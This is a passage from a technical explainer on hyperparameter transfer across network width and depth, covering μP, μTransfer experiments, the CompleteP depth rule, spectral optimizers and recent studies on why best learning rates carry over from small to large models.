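
| Part of the network | Setting | Standard parametrization | μP | μP, width 256 to 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | Initial variance | constant | constant | unchanged |
| Embedding | Learning rate | constant | constant | unchanged |
| Hidden layers | Initial variance | 1/n | 1/n | divided by 16 |
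| Hidden layers | Learning rate | constant | 1/n | divided by 16 |
| Output layer | Initial variance | 1/n | 1/n² | divided by 256 |
| Output layer | Learning rate | constant | 1/n | divided by 16 |
| Attention | Query-key sum divided by | √d | d | 16 times the divisor, if d grows with n |

Suppose an engineer finds that 0.004 is the best learning rate at width 256. At width 4,096, the learning rate stays at 0.004 for the embedding but drops to 0.00025 for the hidden and output layers. The rules only describe how settings change with width, so one can define them to match the standard parametrization at any base width. The exponents depend on the optimizer. For plain gradient descent, the learning rate is proportional to n for the embedding, constant for hidden layers and proportional to 1/n for the output, because the size of the gradients changes with width.

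Lowering the network's single learning rate does not fix the standard parametrization. Dividing it by 16 would restrain the hidden layers, but the embeddings would then learn 16 times more slowly. Yang and colleagues measured this imbalance over the first four Adam steps in transformers of various widths. Under the standard parametrization, output scores and attention scores changed more in wider networks, while embeddings changed by the same amount at every width. Under μP, the changes in all three stayed stable as width increased. At width 8,192, a μP transformer also reached a lower loss than a standard one whose learning rate they had tuned at full size.

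Published versions of these rules often look different from the table because a network trains identically if a layer's output is multiplied by any constant θ and both its initial weights and its Adam learning rate are divided by θ. With θ = 1/16, the output layer in the example returns to its original variance and learning rate, and the network divides its output scores by 16 instead. This version is easier to program and lets the embedding and output layers share one set of weights, as they do in many transformers.

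### Frozen and evolving features

The same counting determines whether a very wide network can learn new representations of its inputs. An input's features are its activations in the last hidden layer. In *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, Yang and Hu (2020) classified how these features behave as the width n goes to infinity. They considered every rule that sets weight multipliers, initial variances and the learning rate of gradient descent as powers of n. Some of these rules make activations blow up, and others leave the output at its initial value. Under the remaining rules, the features change over a fixed number of steps by an amount proportional to n⁻ʳ, where r depends on the rule. In the limit, the features therefore change if r = 0 and stay fixed if r is positive.

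A network can learn even when its features are almost frozen. In the best-known case, the neural tangent kernel limit, r is 1/2. Each output weight is about 1/√n in size and each feature moves by about 1/√n in the matching direction, so the n contributions of about 1/n add up to a change in the output that does not shrink with width. Training on one example then changes the prediction for another by an amount that depends on a fixed function of the two inputs, called a kernel. This is the lazy training described in the previous section. Yang and Hu proved that, for common smooth nonlinear functions, every stable rule under which the output learns gives either evolving features or kernel behaviour, but not both.

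The standard parametrization falls on the frozen side. It is stable at large widths only if its learning rate falls as 1/n, which makes r equal to 1/2. Real networks in this parametrization still learn features because they are far from infinitely wide, but the theorem implies that this ability fades as they widen. Under μP, r is 0, and every layer's weights change as much as they can without making the network unstable.

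Yang and Hu computed both limits exactly for Word2Vec, an early method of representing words as lists of numbers. The representations of American cities and states separated into groups when the features evolved, but were essentially random when the features were frozen. The evolving limit also did better on word analogies than finite networks, which approached its accuracy as they widened. Pretraining is useless in the frozen limit because it doesn't change the features, so this limit poorly describes language models, which depend on pretraining. *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) extends the classification from gradient descent to Adam and similar optimizers.

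This classification is the basis for the claim that only μP lets hyperparameters transfer across widths. Under any other rule with evolving features, at least one layer updates so little that it stays at its initial values in the infinite-width limit. Its learning rate would then affect a narrow network but not an infinitely wide one, so the best value could not carry over. Strictly, this argument holds only in the limit.

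### Three assumptions behind the 1/n rule

Yang and Hu let the width go to infinity while the number of training steps stays fixed. Real training runs are far from this limit. For example, BERT-large, a language model with a width of 1,024, was trained for a million steps. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their reasoning assumes a width much larger than the number of training steps, and they rely on experiments to show that the rules still work.

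The theory also assumes that updates stay fully aligned with the inputs throughout training, so their effect on activations grows in proportion to n. If the alignment disappeared, the effect would grow as √n, and the learning rate would need to fall by only a factor of 4 between widths 256 and 4,096. Later measurements cast doubt on this assumption for most of a long training run.

The third assumption is a fixed dataset. Engineers normally train larger models on more text, but μP does not account for the amount of data. Yang and colleagues excluded settings meant mainly to prevent overfitting, such as weight decay and dropout (randomly switching off units during training), because how strong they should be depends on the size of the dataset as well as the size of the network.

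### The 2022 transfer experiments

Yang and colleagues used the name μTransfer for tuning a narrow network under μP and copying its best settings to a wide one. They started with small image classifiers with widths from 256 to 8,192. Over this range, the best learning rate shifted by roughly a factor of ten under the standard parametrization but stayed in place under μP.

A machine translation test compared μTransfer with direct tuning, using the same amount of computation for each. The target had 40 million parameters, and the proxy, a quarter as wide, had 4 million, so the computation allowed five trials on the target or 64 on the proxy. Over 25 repetitions of the search, the median translation score was 35.33 with μTransfer and 35.00 with direct tuning. The software's default settings, which others had presumably tuned with care, scored 35.40. μTransfer was also more reliable, with a 25th-percentile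 score of 35.27, compared with 33.62 for direct tuning. Under the standard parametrization, copying settings from the proxy to the target made training diverge. Microsoft, where Yang worked, estimated that μTransfer reduced the computation needed for tuning by about a factor of ten at every level tested.

Yang and colleagues tuned BERT-large, which has 350 million parameters, using a proxy with 13 million. They tried 256 combinations of settings on the proxy, training each for a tenth of the full number of steps. Each proxy step took about 1/22 of the compute of a full-size step, so the search took roughly as much compute as training BERT-large once. With the transferred settings, BERT-large reached a test loss of 1.683, compared with 1.731 for a well-tuned published version. Settings from the same search also reduced the loss of BERT-base, which has 110 million parameters, from 1.995 to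 1.970.

The largest test used a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters and a width of 4,096. Its proxy had the same design at width 256, with about 40 million parameters. The search took 467 proxy runs, 350 on 4 billion tokens each and 117 on 16 billion each, while the full model trained on 300 billion. Tuning used about 7% as much compute as the final run. The tuned model reached a validation loss of 1.98, against 2.03 for a new run with GPT-3's original settings, and on most tasks it performed about as well as the published GPT-3 model with 13 billion parameters.

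This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks. Yang and colleagues discovered afterwards that the new baseline run had used an older form of attention by mistake. The tuned model also ran at higher numerical precision, because it kept diverging at the baseline's precision, and it followed a different learning-rate schedule. Nobody searched for the best settings at full size, so the result shows that the transferred settings were good but not that they were the best. The proxy runs were also far shorter than the target run. Good settings were similar at 4 billion and 16 billion tokens, but applying them at 300 billion was an extrapolation, like Froude's extension of his friction measurements to longer hulls.

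A less famous experiment in the same paper comes closer to dynamic similarity. Certain settings made a transformer of width 8,192 diverge midway through training. Yang and colleagues translated these settings back to width 256 and reproduced the divergence. They traced it to attention scores that had blown up in the small network, and later confirmed the same cause in the large one. In a broader comparison, a learning rate destabilized a wide network exactly when its translated value destabilized the narrow one. The loss curves did not coincide, because the wide networks reached lower losses, but the onset of instability did, much like the change in drag on the steel ball and the tiny sphere in helium.

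### Depth and the residual multiplier

Large models are deeper as well as wider, and the width rules do not cover depth, so in 2022 Yang and colleagues tested whether settings transferred between depths. The best learning rate transferred reasonably well in transformers that normalize activations at the start of each block, but not in those that normalize them at the end. The best initial weight size didn't transfer well.

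A transformer's hidden layers form a stack of blocks, and each block adds a correction to the list of numbers passing through. Theories of depth scale this correction by a power of the number of layers L:

new list = old list + L⁻ᵅ × block's output.

The contrast between √n and n recurs in the choice of α. Before training, the blocks' contributions are random and their sum grows as √L, so α = 1/2 keeps it bounded. Their updates are aligned and add up in proportion to L, so each block should contribute a change of order 1/L. With α = 1/2, the multiplier provides only a factor of 1/√L, so the Adam learning rate must also fall as 1/√L. With α = 1, the learning rate can stay constant. For example, going from 2 layers to 128 requires dividing both the multiplier and the learning rate by 8 if α is 1/2, or dividing only the multiplier by 64 if α is 1.

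Both choices keep activations and their updates stable. Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't be lazy*, argue that α = 1/2 nevertheless makes deep networks lazy. Suppose that a block multiplies its input by two weight matrices, A and then B. When training changes both, the product BA changes by

ΔB·A + B·ΔA + ΔB·ΔA.

A linear approximation would give only the first two terms. The last term makes the block nonlinear in its weights. If α is 1/2, each matrix changes by an amount proportional to 1/√L, so the last term shrinks at that rate relative to the others. At 64 times the depth, its relative size is an eighth of what it was. If α is 1, the last term keeps its relative size as depth grows. Dey and colleagues call this complete feature learning and named the parametrization with α = 1 CompleteP. It uses μP's rules for width and adds rules for normalization layers, biases, weight decay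 and the small constant in Adam's denominator.

They trained transformers of 2 to 128 layers on 300 million tokens each. The best learning rate and initial weight size stayed the same at all depths only with α = 1. In longer runs, with 20 tokens per parameter, the loss was much less sensitive to the learning rate, but CompleteP still did best. The table shows the final losses for models with about 1.5 billion parameters, not counting embeddings.

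| Model shape | μP, no depth rule | α = 1/2 | CompleteP (α = 1) | Compute saved by CompleteP compared with μP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 layers, width 1,984 | 2.302 | 2.326 | 2.286 | 11.8% |
| 179 layers, width 832 | 2.386 | 2.417 | 2.330 | 34.4% |

The savings estimates rely on a curve fitted to only three points, though it is used here to interpolate, not to predict larger models. Setting α = 1/2 did worse than using no depth rule. The benefit is moderate for models of ordinary shape and larger for unusually deep ones. CompleteP therefore also changes which shapes are worth considering. With it, a network only 12 times as wide as it was deep came within 1% of the best loss, whereas under μP the ratio had to be about 39.

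### The 2026 disagreement over depth

In 2023, before CompleteP, Yang and others argued that α = 1/2 worked best in practice and that no exponent gave true transfer across depth. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling*, attribute much of the conflict to the different kinds of block assumed in each theory. If a block contains a single weight matrix, the term ΔB·ΔA does not exist, and a multiplier of either 1/√L or 1/L satisfies the conditions. If it contains two or more, as transformer blocks do, only 1/L satisfies them, so the analysis favours CompleteP for transformers. In experiments on small language models modelled on GPT-2, the 1/L rule transferred reliably, while the 1/√L rule often failed. The derivation covers one training step of a linear network, and extending it to real training requires further assumptions.

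In *Learning Rate Transfer and Feature Learning Across Depth for Constrained Spectral Optimizers*, Pot, Lefebvre and colleagues (2026) tested an optimizer called Scion on language and image models. They report that the learning rate transfers for any α between 1/2 and 1 if it scales as L^(α−1), although feature learning is complete only at α = 1. If that is right, lazy learning alone cannot explain why α = 1/2 failed to transfer for Dey and colleagues, who used AdamW.

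*Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026) studies transformers that keep their activations at a constant length. Lowering the learning rate as 1/√L, where L is the depth, broke transfer, and keeping it constant seemed better. This agrees with CompleteP's constant learning rate, but the paper suggests the result is probably an artefact of the architecture, in which training itself adjusts the block multipliers. *Hyperparameter Transfer Laws for Non-Recurrent Multi-Path Neural Networks* (2026) finds that the best learning rate in image networks falls roughly as L^(−1.5). This does not necessarily contradict CompleteP's constant rate, because the right exponent depends on what else changes with depth.

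For transformers trained with AdamW, the evidence clearly favours a depth exponent of α = 1. No single exponent holds for every architecture and optimizer, and the explanation for why α = 1 works well is less settled than the evidence that it does.

### Other optimizers and architectures

Several recent language models, including Kimi and DeepSeek models, were trained with Muon, an optimizer to which the scaling rules for Adam do not apply. Adam adjusts each weight separately, whereas Muon treats a layer's weights as one matrix and reshapes the update so that it acts about equally strongly in all directions. Scion generalizes this approach. Researchers call both spectral optimizers because they control a matrix's spectral norm, which is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector.

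The spectral norm gives a version of μP that works for any optimizer. For a square hidden layer, the weight matrix and its update at each step should both have a spectral norm that does not depend on width. At width n, an aligned Adam update with entries of size η stretches a vector by about ηn, so the learning rate should again fall as 1/n. In the variant of Muon used for Kimi, the update of a square matrix has a norm of 0.2η√n, so the learning rate should fall as 1/√n, or by a factor of 4 between widths 256 and 4,096. For Scion with weight decay, Pot and colleagues prove that the best learning rate does not depend on the width of the hidden layers. Each optimizer therefore needs its own exponent to meet the same condition on activations and their updates. A single network may even need two sets of rules, as in *MuCon* (2026), which applies spectral rules to the hidden matrices and keeps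 AdamW for the embedding and output layers.

New architectures also require new derivations. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) covers models that combine attention with state-space layers, which carry a running summary of the text forward instead of comparing pairs of tokens. The large-scale tests of μP it cites were on pure transformers of up to 10 billion parameters. Researchers have also applied μTransfer to mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel subnetworks. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites recent work finding that μTransfer helps mainly early in training unless engineers also adjust the weight decay.

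## What it means for a hyperparameter to transfer

In the image classifiers of Yang and colleagues, the best learning rate under μP stayed the same as width grew from 256 to 8,192. This supports two claims. The first is that the best value converges as width grows, though perhaps only at widths too large to test. The second is that a value tuned on a narrow network performs almost as well on a wide one as the wide network's own best value. The first claim does not imply the second, which is the one engineers need.

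In *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer*, Ghosh, Wu and Bietti (2025) separate the two claims by asking how the best base value of a hyperparameter, such as η₀ in η = η₀/n, changes as the width n grows.

### Weak transfer and what theorists have proved

Weak transfer means that the best base value converges to a finite limit as width grows. The limit must be nonzero, because a learning rate of zero means no training. Ghosh and colleagues also require the curve of loss against the hyperparameter to approach a limiting curve with a single minimum and a clear rise on either side. If that curve were flat at the bottom, many values would do equally well and it would hardly matter which one an engineer transferred.

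Two different scaling rules can both have weak transfer only if they lead to the same best loss at infinite width. Suppose rule A leads to a worse loss than rule B. An engineer using rule A could copy rule B's best settings by multiplying the base values by suitable powers of n. In wide enough networks these settings would give a lower loss, so the best base values under rule A would have to keep changing as width grows. This makes precise the earlier argument that only μP transfers, but it applies only to tasks where learning new features is an advantage.

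Hayou (2025), in *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP*, gave the first proof that the best learning rate converges, for a much simplified network. The network has no nonlinear functions. Only its L hidden layers train, by plain gradient descent on all the examples at once, and the loss is the squared error. After one step the output is a polynomial in the learning rate:

f = f₀ + φ₁η + φ₂η² + … + φ_L η^L.

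Under μP, f₀ and all the coefficients except φ₁ shrink to zero as the network widens, so the loss becomes a quadratic in η. For a single training example with target y and inputs whose mean square is q, φ₁ tends to Lqy. The output then equals the target, and the loss is at its minimum, when η = 1/(Lq), which does not depend on width. For three hidden layers and inputs of typical size 1, the best learning rate is one third.

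At width n, the best learning rate after one step is within O(1/√n) of this limit. Under the standard parametrization, the best learning rate falls to zero as the width grows. For later steps the polynomial is much more complicated, but Hayou proves that its coefficients still converge, and that the best learning rate does too if the limiting loss has a single minimum. The proof for later steps gives no rate of convergence.

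The theorem covers linear networks trained with gradient descent for a fixed number of steps. In Hayou's experiments, the best learning rate also converged in nonlinear networks with up to 27 layers trained with Adam. In slides for a talk of the same title, Hayou (2026) lists as an open question whether convergence is fast enough to be useful.

Hayou compares different widths after the same number of steps, but engineers also save compute by making their proxy runs shorter. Hong and Wang (2025) prove in *On the Provable Separation of Scales in Maximal Update Parameterization* that very wide μP networks learn on two time scales. Large-scale quantities such as the shape of the loss landscape settle almost immediately, while individual weights change much more slowly. A hyperparameter that looks best early in training should therefore remain close to the best. The result also predicts a lag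 between a change in the learning rate and the response of the loss.

If this theorem applies to large language models, it helps to justify tuning GPT-3 on proxy runs far shorter than the full run. But Hong and Wang assume a "width-dominance regime", in which certain terms of the training dynamics outweigh the rest as width grows. This assumption may not hold in real training runs, which have far more steps than a layer has units.

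### The three gaps

To measure how useful a small network's best setting is, Ghosh and colleagues compare width n with infinite width and define three gaps:

- The loss gap, a, is the difference in loss between the best network of width n and the best infinitely wide one.
- The hyperparameter gap, b, is the distance between the best settings at the two widths.
- The transfer gap, c, is the loss that an infinitely wide network gives up by using the setting that is best at width n.

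Near a smooth minimum, the loss rises as the square of the distance from it, so c is proportional to b². Weak transfer also limits how large b can be. If the loss curve at width n lies within ε of the limiting curve everywhere, then the best setting at width n has a loss on the limiting curve at most 2ε above that curve's minimum. Because the limiting curve rises quadratically near its minimum, the best settings on the two curves differ by at most a constant times √ε. If ε is comparable to a, as Ghosh and colleagues assume, b is at most of order √a and c is at most of order a.

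Transfer is fast if c shrinks faster than a, which happens exactly when b shrinks faster than √a. The table shows two cases at width 1,000, both with a = 1/n and all constant factors set to 1.

| Gap at width 1,000 | b = 1/n | b = 1/√n |
|---|---|---|
| Loss gap a | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Square root of a | 0.032 | 0.032 |
| Hyperparameter gap b | 0.001 | 0.032 |
| Transfer gap c = b² | 0.000001 | 0.001 |

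With b = 1/n, using the learning rate tuned at width 1,000 in an infinitely wide network forfeits a thousandth of the gain from widening. With b = 1/√n, it forfeits the entire gain, so the infinitely wide network would do no better than the network of width 1,000. Tuning at width 10,000 instead would forfeit a ten-thousandth of the gain from widening further in the first case, but still all of it in the second. The best learning rate converges as width grows in both cases, so both count as weak transfer.

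### When transfer saves compute

Whether transfer beats direct tuning depends on the same condition. Ghosh and colleagues compare two ways to use a fixed amount of compute, F. In direct tuning, the engineer tries a grid of settings on networks of one width and keeps the best network. In transfer, the engineer tries the grid on narrow networks and then trains one wide network with the winning setting. A run at width n takes n² operations, up to a constant factor, so in direct tuning a wider network means fewer trials and a coarser grid.

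For one hyperparameter, with a = 1/n and b = n^(−β), the loss above the infinite-width optimum shrinks with compute as

- F^(−2/5) for direct tuning,
- F^(−1/2) + F^(−2β/(β+2)) for transfer.

The first term for transfer comes from the finite width of the final network, and the second from setting its hyperparameter imperfectly. If β is 1, the second term is F^(−2/3), which soon becomes negligible, and transfer does better than direct tuning. A thousand times more compute then divides the excess loss by about 32 with transfer but by only about 16 with direct tuning. If β is 1/2, the second term is F^(−2/5), and the advantage disappears, because the proxy has to widen with the budget at the same rate as the networks in direct tuning.

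More generally, if a shrinks as n^(−α), transfer improves faster with compute than direct tuning if and only if β is greater than α/2. The theorem covers only rates, not constant factors, so slow transfer could still save a fixed share of the tuning compute. It also assumes a grid search with no prior knowledge of where the best setting lies.

### Fast and slow cases

Nobody can train an infinitely wide network, so outside solvable models researchers have to estimate the rates by fitting curves to results at finite widths, using a fine grid of hyperparameter settings at each width. Ghosh and colleagues calculated all three gaps for random features regression, in which the first layer keeps its random weights and only the output layer is fitted. The hyperparameter is a penalty on large output weights. Both a and b shrink as 1/n, and c shrinks at least as fast as 1/n², which proves that transfer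 is fast in this model.

For a slow case, they trained two-layer networks under μP to decide whether a point in 64 dimensions lies inside or outside a ball. The best learning rate approached a limit but was still drifting upwards, and the fitted b was about proportional to √a. They suspect the task is the cause, because describing the ball accurately takes a very large number of units, so networks of practical width may approximate the infinite-width network poorly.

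Ghosh and colleagues trained four-layer transformers with widths from 128 to 2,048 on Wikipedia text. With Adam, the best learning rate at width 128 was essentially optimal at every larger width, although the loss gap shrank with width n only as n^(−0.52). With Muon, the best learning rate shifted more, and the setting from width 128 became noticeably worse in wide networks, though Muon's better overall performance made up for this. In a second test of Muon, on a larger collection of web text, the best learning rate also shifted, but the loss curves were so flat that this made very little difference to the loss. A plot of the best learning rate against width can therefore suggest poor transfer even when reusing the narrow model's learning rate would barely increase the loss.

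### The jump at width 8,192

The best learning rate can also appear to converge as a network widens and then change suddenly. Ghosh and colleagues trained another two-layer network under μP to estimate a quantity that depended on only 15 of its 64 inputs. Each run lasted 16,384 Adam steps, with 256 examples per step. As the network widened, the best learning rate steadily approached about 0.1. At width 8,192 it jumped to another value, and the earlier optimum was clearly wrong for wider networks.

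The loss curve had two valleys, and the best learning rate jumped when the lowest point moved from one to the other. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that the network had two ways to reduce its loss. Training the first layer can change both the direction and the strength of each unit's response, while training the second can change only the strength. The two layers need not have the same best learning rate, and the balance between them may change with width. In support of this explanation, dividing the second layer's learning rate by 50 left the curves with roughly one valley, made the best learning rate transfer more stably, and lowered the loss.

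μP fixes how each layer's learning rate changes with width, but not the constant ratio between the layers. In this experiment that ratio mattered, and the usual choice of equal base values was a poor one. It resembles a variable missing from the list in dimensional analysis.

A steady trend in small networks therefore doesn't rule out a jump in larger ones. Applying a test at width 4,096 to a network of width 8,192 is an extrapolation. Engineers can reduce the risk by looking at the whole loss curve instead of only its lowest point, since a second minimum may be visible before it becomes the lower one. They can also repeat the search at the largest width their compute allows. The task was artificial, and the small language models showed no comparable jump, but they were only tested up to width 2,048.

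### Whether any trend can pass for an invariant

A more basic objection is that any regular trend can be made to look like transfer. Suppose the best learning rate η is 0.0080 at width 256, 0.0049 at width 512 and 0.0030 at width 1,024. It falls with width n as n^(−0.7), so ηn^0.7 is about 0.39 at all three widths. An engineer could call this product the base learning rate and say that its best value does not depend on width, but that would only restate a fitted law in different notation. Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, raise this objection and ask what then distinguishes μP.

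Theorists derived μP's exponents before the experiments, so a best learning rate that stays constant across widths was a prediction that could have failed. Under the same rules, wide and narrow transformers also became unstable at corresponding settings, which a curve fitted to the best learning rates would give no reason to expect. But derived exponents can still be inaccurate, and an engineer might reasonably prefer fitted ones that work better. Kalra and Barkeshli therefore propose measures that apply equally to derived and fitted exponents.

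They describe the loss near the best learning rate by

L = L∞ + An^(−α) + ½Cn^γ (ν − ν∞ − Bn^(−β))²,

where ν is the base-2 logarithm of the learning rate after removal of its main trend with width. The first two terms give the best loss at width n. The expression in brackets is the distance from the best learning rate, and Cn^γ is the curvature of the valley. All the other letters stand for constants fitted to the runs. From this formula they obtain three measures:

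- The predictability error, E, is the mean squared difference between the measured losses and the formula. If it is large, extrapolation is unreliable whatever the best learning rate seems to do.
- The robustness exponent, κ = α − 2β + γ, shows whether mistakes in the learning rate become more or less serious as networks widen.
- The loss penalty at large size, R(∞), is the difference between the parametrization's fitted L∞ and the lowest L∞ of any parametrization in the comparison. It exposes rules that transfer well but train poor networks.

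A learning rate that is off by about as much as the remaining drift, Bn^(−β), raises the loss in proportion to n^(γ−2β). The reduction in loss still available from more width is proportional to n^(−α). The first divided by the second scales as n^κ, which gives the formula for κ. When κ is negative, such errors matter less as width grows. If the curvature does not change with width, γ is zero and a negative κ is the same condition as fast transfer. In the example at width 1,000, κ is −1 for b = 1/n and 0 for b = 1/√n. κ does not cover fixed errors, such as those from the spacing of a coarse grid, because these do not shrink with the drift.

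Kalra and Barkeshli applied the measures to transformers with widths from 128 to 2,048, each trained for 10,000 steps of about a million tokens. Their comparison also tests the objection, because they gave the standard parametrization a learning rate proportional to 1/n in every layer, which removes its main trend just as relabelling would. Its best base learning rate then also converged to a finite value, its κ was strongly negative like μP's, and its loss penalty was only slightly worse. It was clearly worse only in predictability, where its error was about three times μP's 0.0034 because unstable training made its loss curves noisy. Kalra and Barkeshli trace most of this difference to the learning rate of the embedding layer.

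Relabelling can also produce a constant best learning rate, so this property does not set μP apart. μP's advantage in these experiments was that the loss changed smoothly enough with width and learning rate for small runs to be informative. The evidence is limited because the largest models had about 1 billion parameters and each configuration ran only once. The value of κ is also imprecise when the best learning rate hardly moves, because the data then fit both very slow and very fast convergence. Kalra and Barkeshli chose fast convergence in such cases and capped the exponents at 2, so μP's κ of −2.64 is better evidence that κ is negative than of its exact size.

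Robustness was weaker when the amount of data grew with the model, as it usually does in practice. With 20 tokens per parameter and no weight decay, κ was negative for most parametrizations, but it rose to about zero as weight decay increased. Kalra and Barkeshli think the likely cause is their weight decay rule, which keeps the product of learning rate and weight decay constant across widths. That rule assumes a fixed number of steps, but here the number grew as n². Making the product fall as 1/n² reduced the shift in the best learning rate, but the shape of the loss curves still changed with width.

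## Why learning rates transfer when the theory's assumptions fail

The derivation of μP assumes that a layer has far more units than the run has steps, and that weight updates stay aligned with the layer's inputs. Ordinary language-model runs meet neither condition, yet the best learning rate often stays the same as networks widen. Researchers disagree about when alignment is highest, partly because some measure single updates and others measure the total change in the weights since training began. Neither measurement shows full alignment throughout training.

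The proposed explanations are weight decay, the learning rate of the embedding table, and a part of learning that proceeds the same way at every width. Each implies something different about what small and large networks have in common.

### Relative updates and weight decay

Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay May Matter More Than μP for Learning Rate Transfer*, measure every change as a fraction of what it changes. If a layer multiplies its inputs X by a weight matrix W to give the output Y, an update ΔW changes the output by ΔY = ΔW·X, and

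‖ΔY‖/‖Y‖ = (A_ΔW / A_W) × ‖ΔW‖/‖W‖.

The bars denote overall size, which is the square root of the sum of squared entries. A_ΔW is the update's alignment with the inputs, ‖ΔW·X‖ / (‖ΔW‖·‖X‖), and A_W is the same ratio for the weights. Both lie between 0 and 1.

The 1/n rule follows from this formula at the start of training. In a network of width n, random weights have an alignment of about 1/√n, while under μP's assumptions the update's alignment does not depend on width. The alignment ratio therefore grows as √n, and the relative update ‖ΔW‖/‖W‖ has to shrink as 1/√n. With Adam, the relative update at initialization is proportional to η√n, so the learning rate η must fall as 1/n.

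Weight decay changes this later in the run. If successive updates point in unrelated directions, each adds about ‖ΔW‖² to ‖W‖², while decay removes about 2ηλ‖W‖². The weights stop growing when the two balance, which happens at

‖ΔW‖/‖W‖ = √(2ηλ).

From then on, the relative size of each update depends only on the product of the learning rate η and the weight decay λ. With η = 0.004 and λ = 0.1 in the narrow network, each update changes the weights by about 2.8%. In a network 16 times as wide, μP lowers η to 0.00025. If λ stays at 0.1, the relative update settles at 0.7%, a quarter of its value in the narrow network, as μP's theory prescribes. Raising λ to 1.6 instead keeps ηλ the same and returns the relative update to 2.8%. Researchers call this second choice independent weight decay.

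In theory, learning rates should transfer better with standard weight decay, which leaves λ unchanged. Several groups had found the opposite, and Kosson and colleagues confirmed it on LLaMA-type models with up to a billion parameters. Learning rates transferred well with independent weight decay and poorly with standard weight decay, and runs without weight decay fell in between.

In their measurements, the alignment ratio started at a value that depended on width, as μP assumes, but soon fell to about 1 in narrow and wide networks alike, though the published curves follow only one representative layer. Once the ratio is the same across widths, equal relative updates produce equal relative changes in the output, and independent weight decay keeps the relative updates equal. The ratio also fell to about 1 in runs without weight decay, so weight decay compensates for the failed assumption and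 does not cause the failure.

The likely cause is batch size. An update averages contributions from every token in the batch. A token's own contribution aligns perfectly with its own activations. Every other token's contribution is nearly unrelated to them and has an effect weaker by a factor of about √n, but across B tokens these effects add up to about √B times a single one. They dominate once the batch has many more tokens than the layer has inputs. The LLaMA runs had 1,048,576 tokens per batch and at most 6,144 inputs per layer. For a simplified single unit, Kosson and colleagues derive

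A_ΔW ≈ √(1/n + 1/B + φ/(1 + φ)),

where φ measures how strongly the gradients of different tokens agree. If φ is 0.1, as it might be early in training, the alignment is about 0.31 at width 128 and 0.30 at width 2,048, so width hardly matters. Once φ is negligible, the values are 0.09 and 0.02. The update's alignment then shrinks as 1/√n, just as μP assumes only for the weights.

If later training needs no reduction in relative updates, μP's lower learning rate can help only at the beginning. Most runs already start with warmup, a period in which the learning rate rises gradually from a small value. μP with independent weight decay adds a second warmup. In the network 16 times as wide, relative updates start at a sixteenth of the size they would have without μP's scaling, then grow to that size as the weights approach equilibrium.

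Kosson and colleagues tested this idea by removing μP's scaling and lengthening the warmup. Raising the learning rate linearly over the first 10% or even 50% of the run still gave poor transfer. Multiplying the learning rate by an extra factor that grew exponentially from 1/16 to 1 gave good transfer, although it could require tuning and was less stable at high learning rates than μP. The shape of the warmup matters as well as its length, perhaps because a linear warmup raises the learning rate too quickly while alignment is still high. In image classifiers, the extra warmup was unnecessary, but independent weight decay still transferred much better than standard weight decay.

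### The embedding table's learning rate

Kalra and Barkeshli tested the individual rules of μP. Their version of the standard parametrization already has a learning rate of 1/n in every layer, so it differs from μP in only four settings. They trained all 16 combinations of these settings at eight widths, with 20 learning rates and eight strengths of weight decay, for a total of about 20,000 runs of fixed length. They planned about 20,000 more with 20 tokens per parameter.

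| Setting | Standard | μP | Effect of adding μP's rule to standard | Effect of removing it from μP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding learning rate | 1/n | constant | Matches μP on all three measures | Severe instability |
| Normalization-layer learning rate | 1/n | constant | Prediction error about ten times larger | Almost none |
| Query-key sum divided by | √d | d | Fragile transfer (κ = 0.51) | Fragile transfer (κ = 0.88) |
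| Output layer's initial variance | 1/n | 1/n² | Negligible | Instability in narrow networks |

The embedding layer's learning rate accounts for nearly all of μP's advantage here, and it matters most early in training. When Kalra and Barkeshli lowered this rate early in a μP run, the whole network learned much more slowly. Further training closed much of the gap in loss, but a difference of 0.1 to 0.2 remained at the end and was larger when the switch came earlier. Raising the rate early in a standard run removed the instability. They cannot fully explain why a layer that learns too slowly destabilizes the others. One possibility is that, with a single shared rate, the embeddings learn fast enough only when the rate is too high for the other layers to train stably. Consistent with this, standard networks trained smoothly at low learning rates but reached a worse loss.

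The attention result is also odd, because no theory of width scaling distinguishes between the two rules for the divisor. Every attention head had a fixed length d of 64, so the rules differed by a factor of 8 at every width. Yet changing the divisor alone made κ, the robustness exponent, positive in both directions. As with the two-layer network whose best learning rate jumped at width 8,192, constants that μP does not specify can determine whether transfer is reliable.

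These findings conflict less with those of Kosson and colleagues than the two explanations suggest, because each group held fixed what the other varied. Kalra and Barkeshli kept the product of learning rate and weight decay constant across widths in all 16 combinations, so every network had independent weight decay. Kosson and colleagues never lowered the embedding learning rate with width, even in the runs without μP's scaling. Transfer may require both independent weight decay and an embedding learning rate that does not shrink with width.

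Some disagreement remains over how much weight decay contributes to transfer. Kalra and Barkeshli report that their most stable parametrizations transferred reliably without weight decay, and that no amount of it made the least stable ones do so. In their fixed-length runs, stronger weight decay also raised the fitted loss at infinite width. Their runs lasted 10,000 steps, about half as long as the 20-billion-token LLaMA runs. If weight decay becomes the main influence only after the initial weights have faded, shorter runs would understate its importance.

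### A part of learning that does not depend on width

Neither explanation accounts for why a wide network should share a narrow one's best learning rate even though the wide network reaches a lower loss. Ghosh and colleagues propose that part of the reduction in loss comes from a few directions in which networks of every width learn almost identically, and that these directions determine the best learning rate. They attribute the rest to many weaker directions, which improve with width but hardly affect the best learning rate.

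To separate the two, they use the fact that a small step changes the loss by roughly the gradient times the change in each weight, summed over all weights. For a weight matrix with gradient G and update ΔW, this sum equals the sum of the eigenvalues of

½(GᵀΔW + ΔWᵀG).

Each eigenvalue is the contribution of one direction to the change in loss. For every layer and step, Ghosh and colleagues rank the eigenvalues by magnitude and add up the first k. The total across layers and steps is the top-k loss, and the rest of the change in loss is the residual. They apply the method to a running average of the weights, which smooths out oscillations and makes the linear approximation almost exact.

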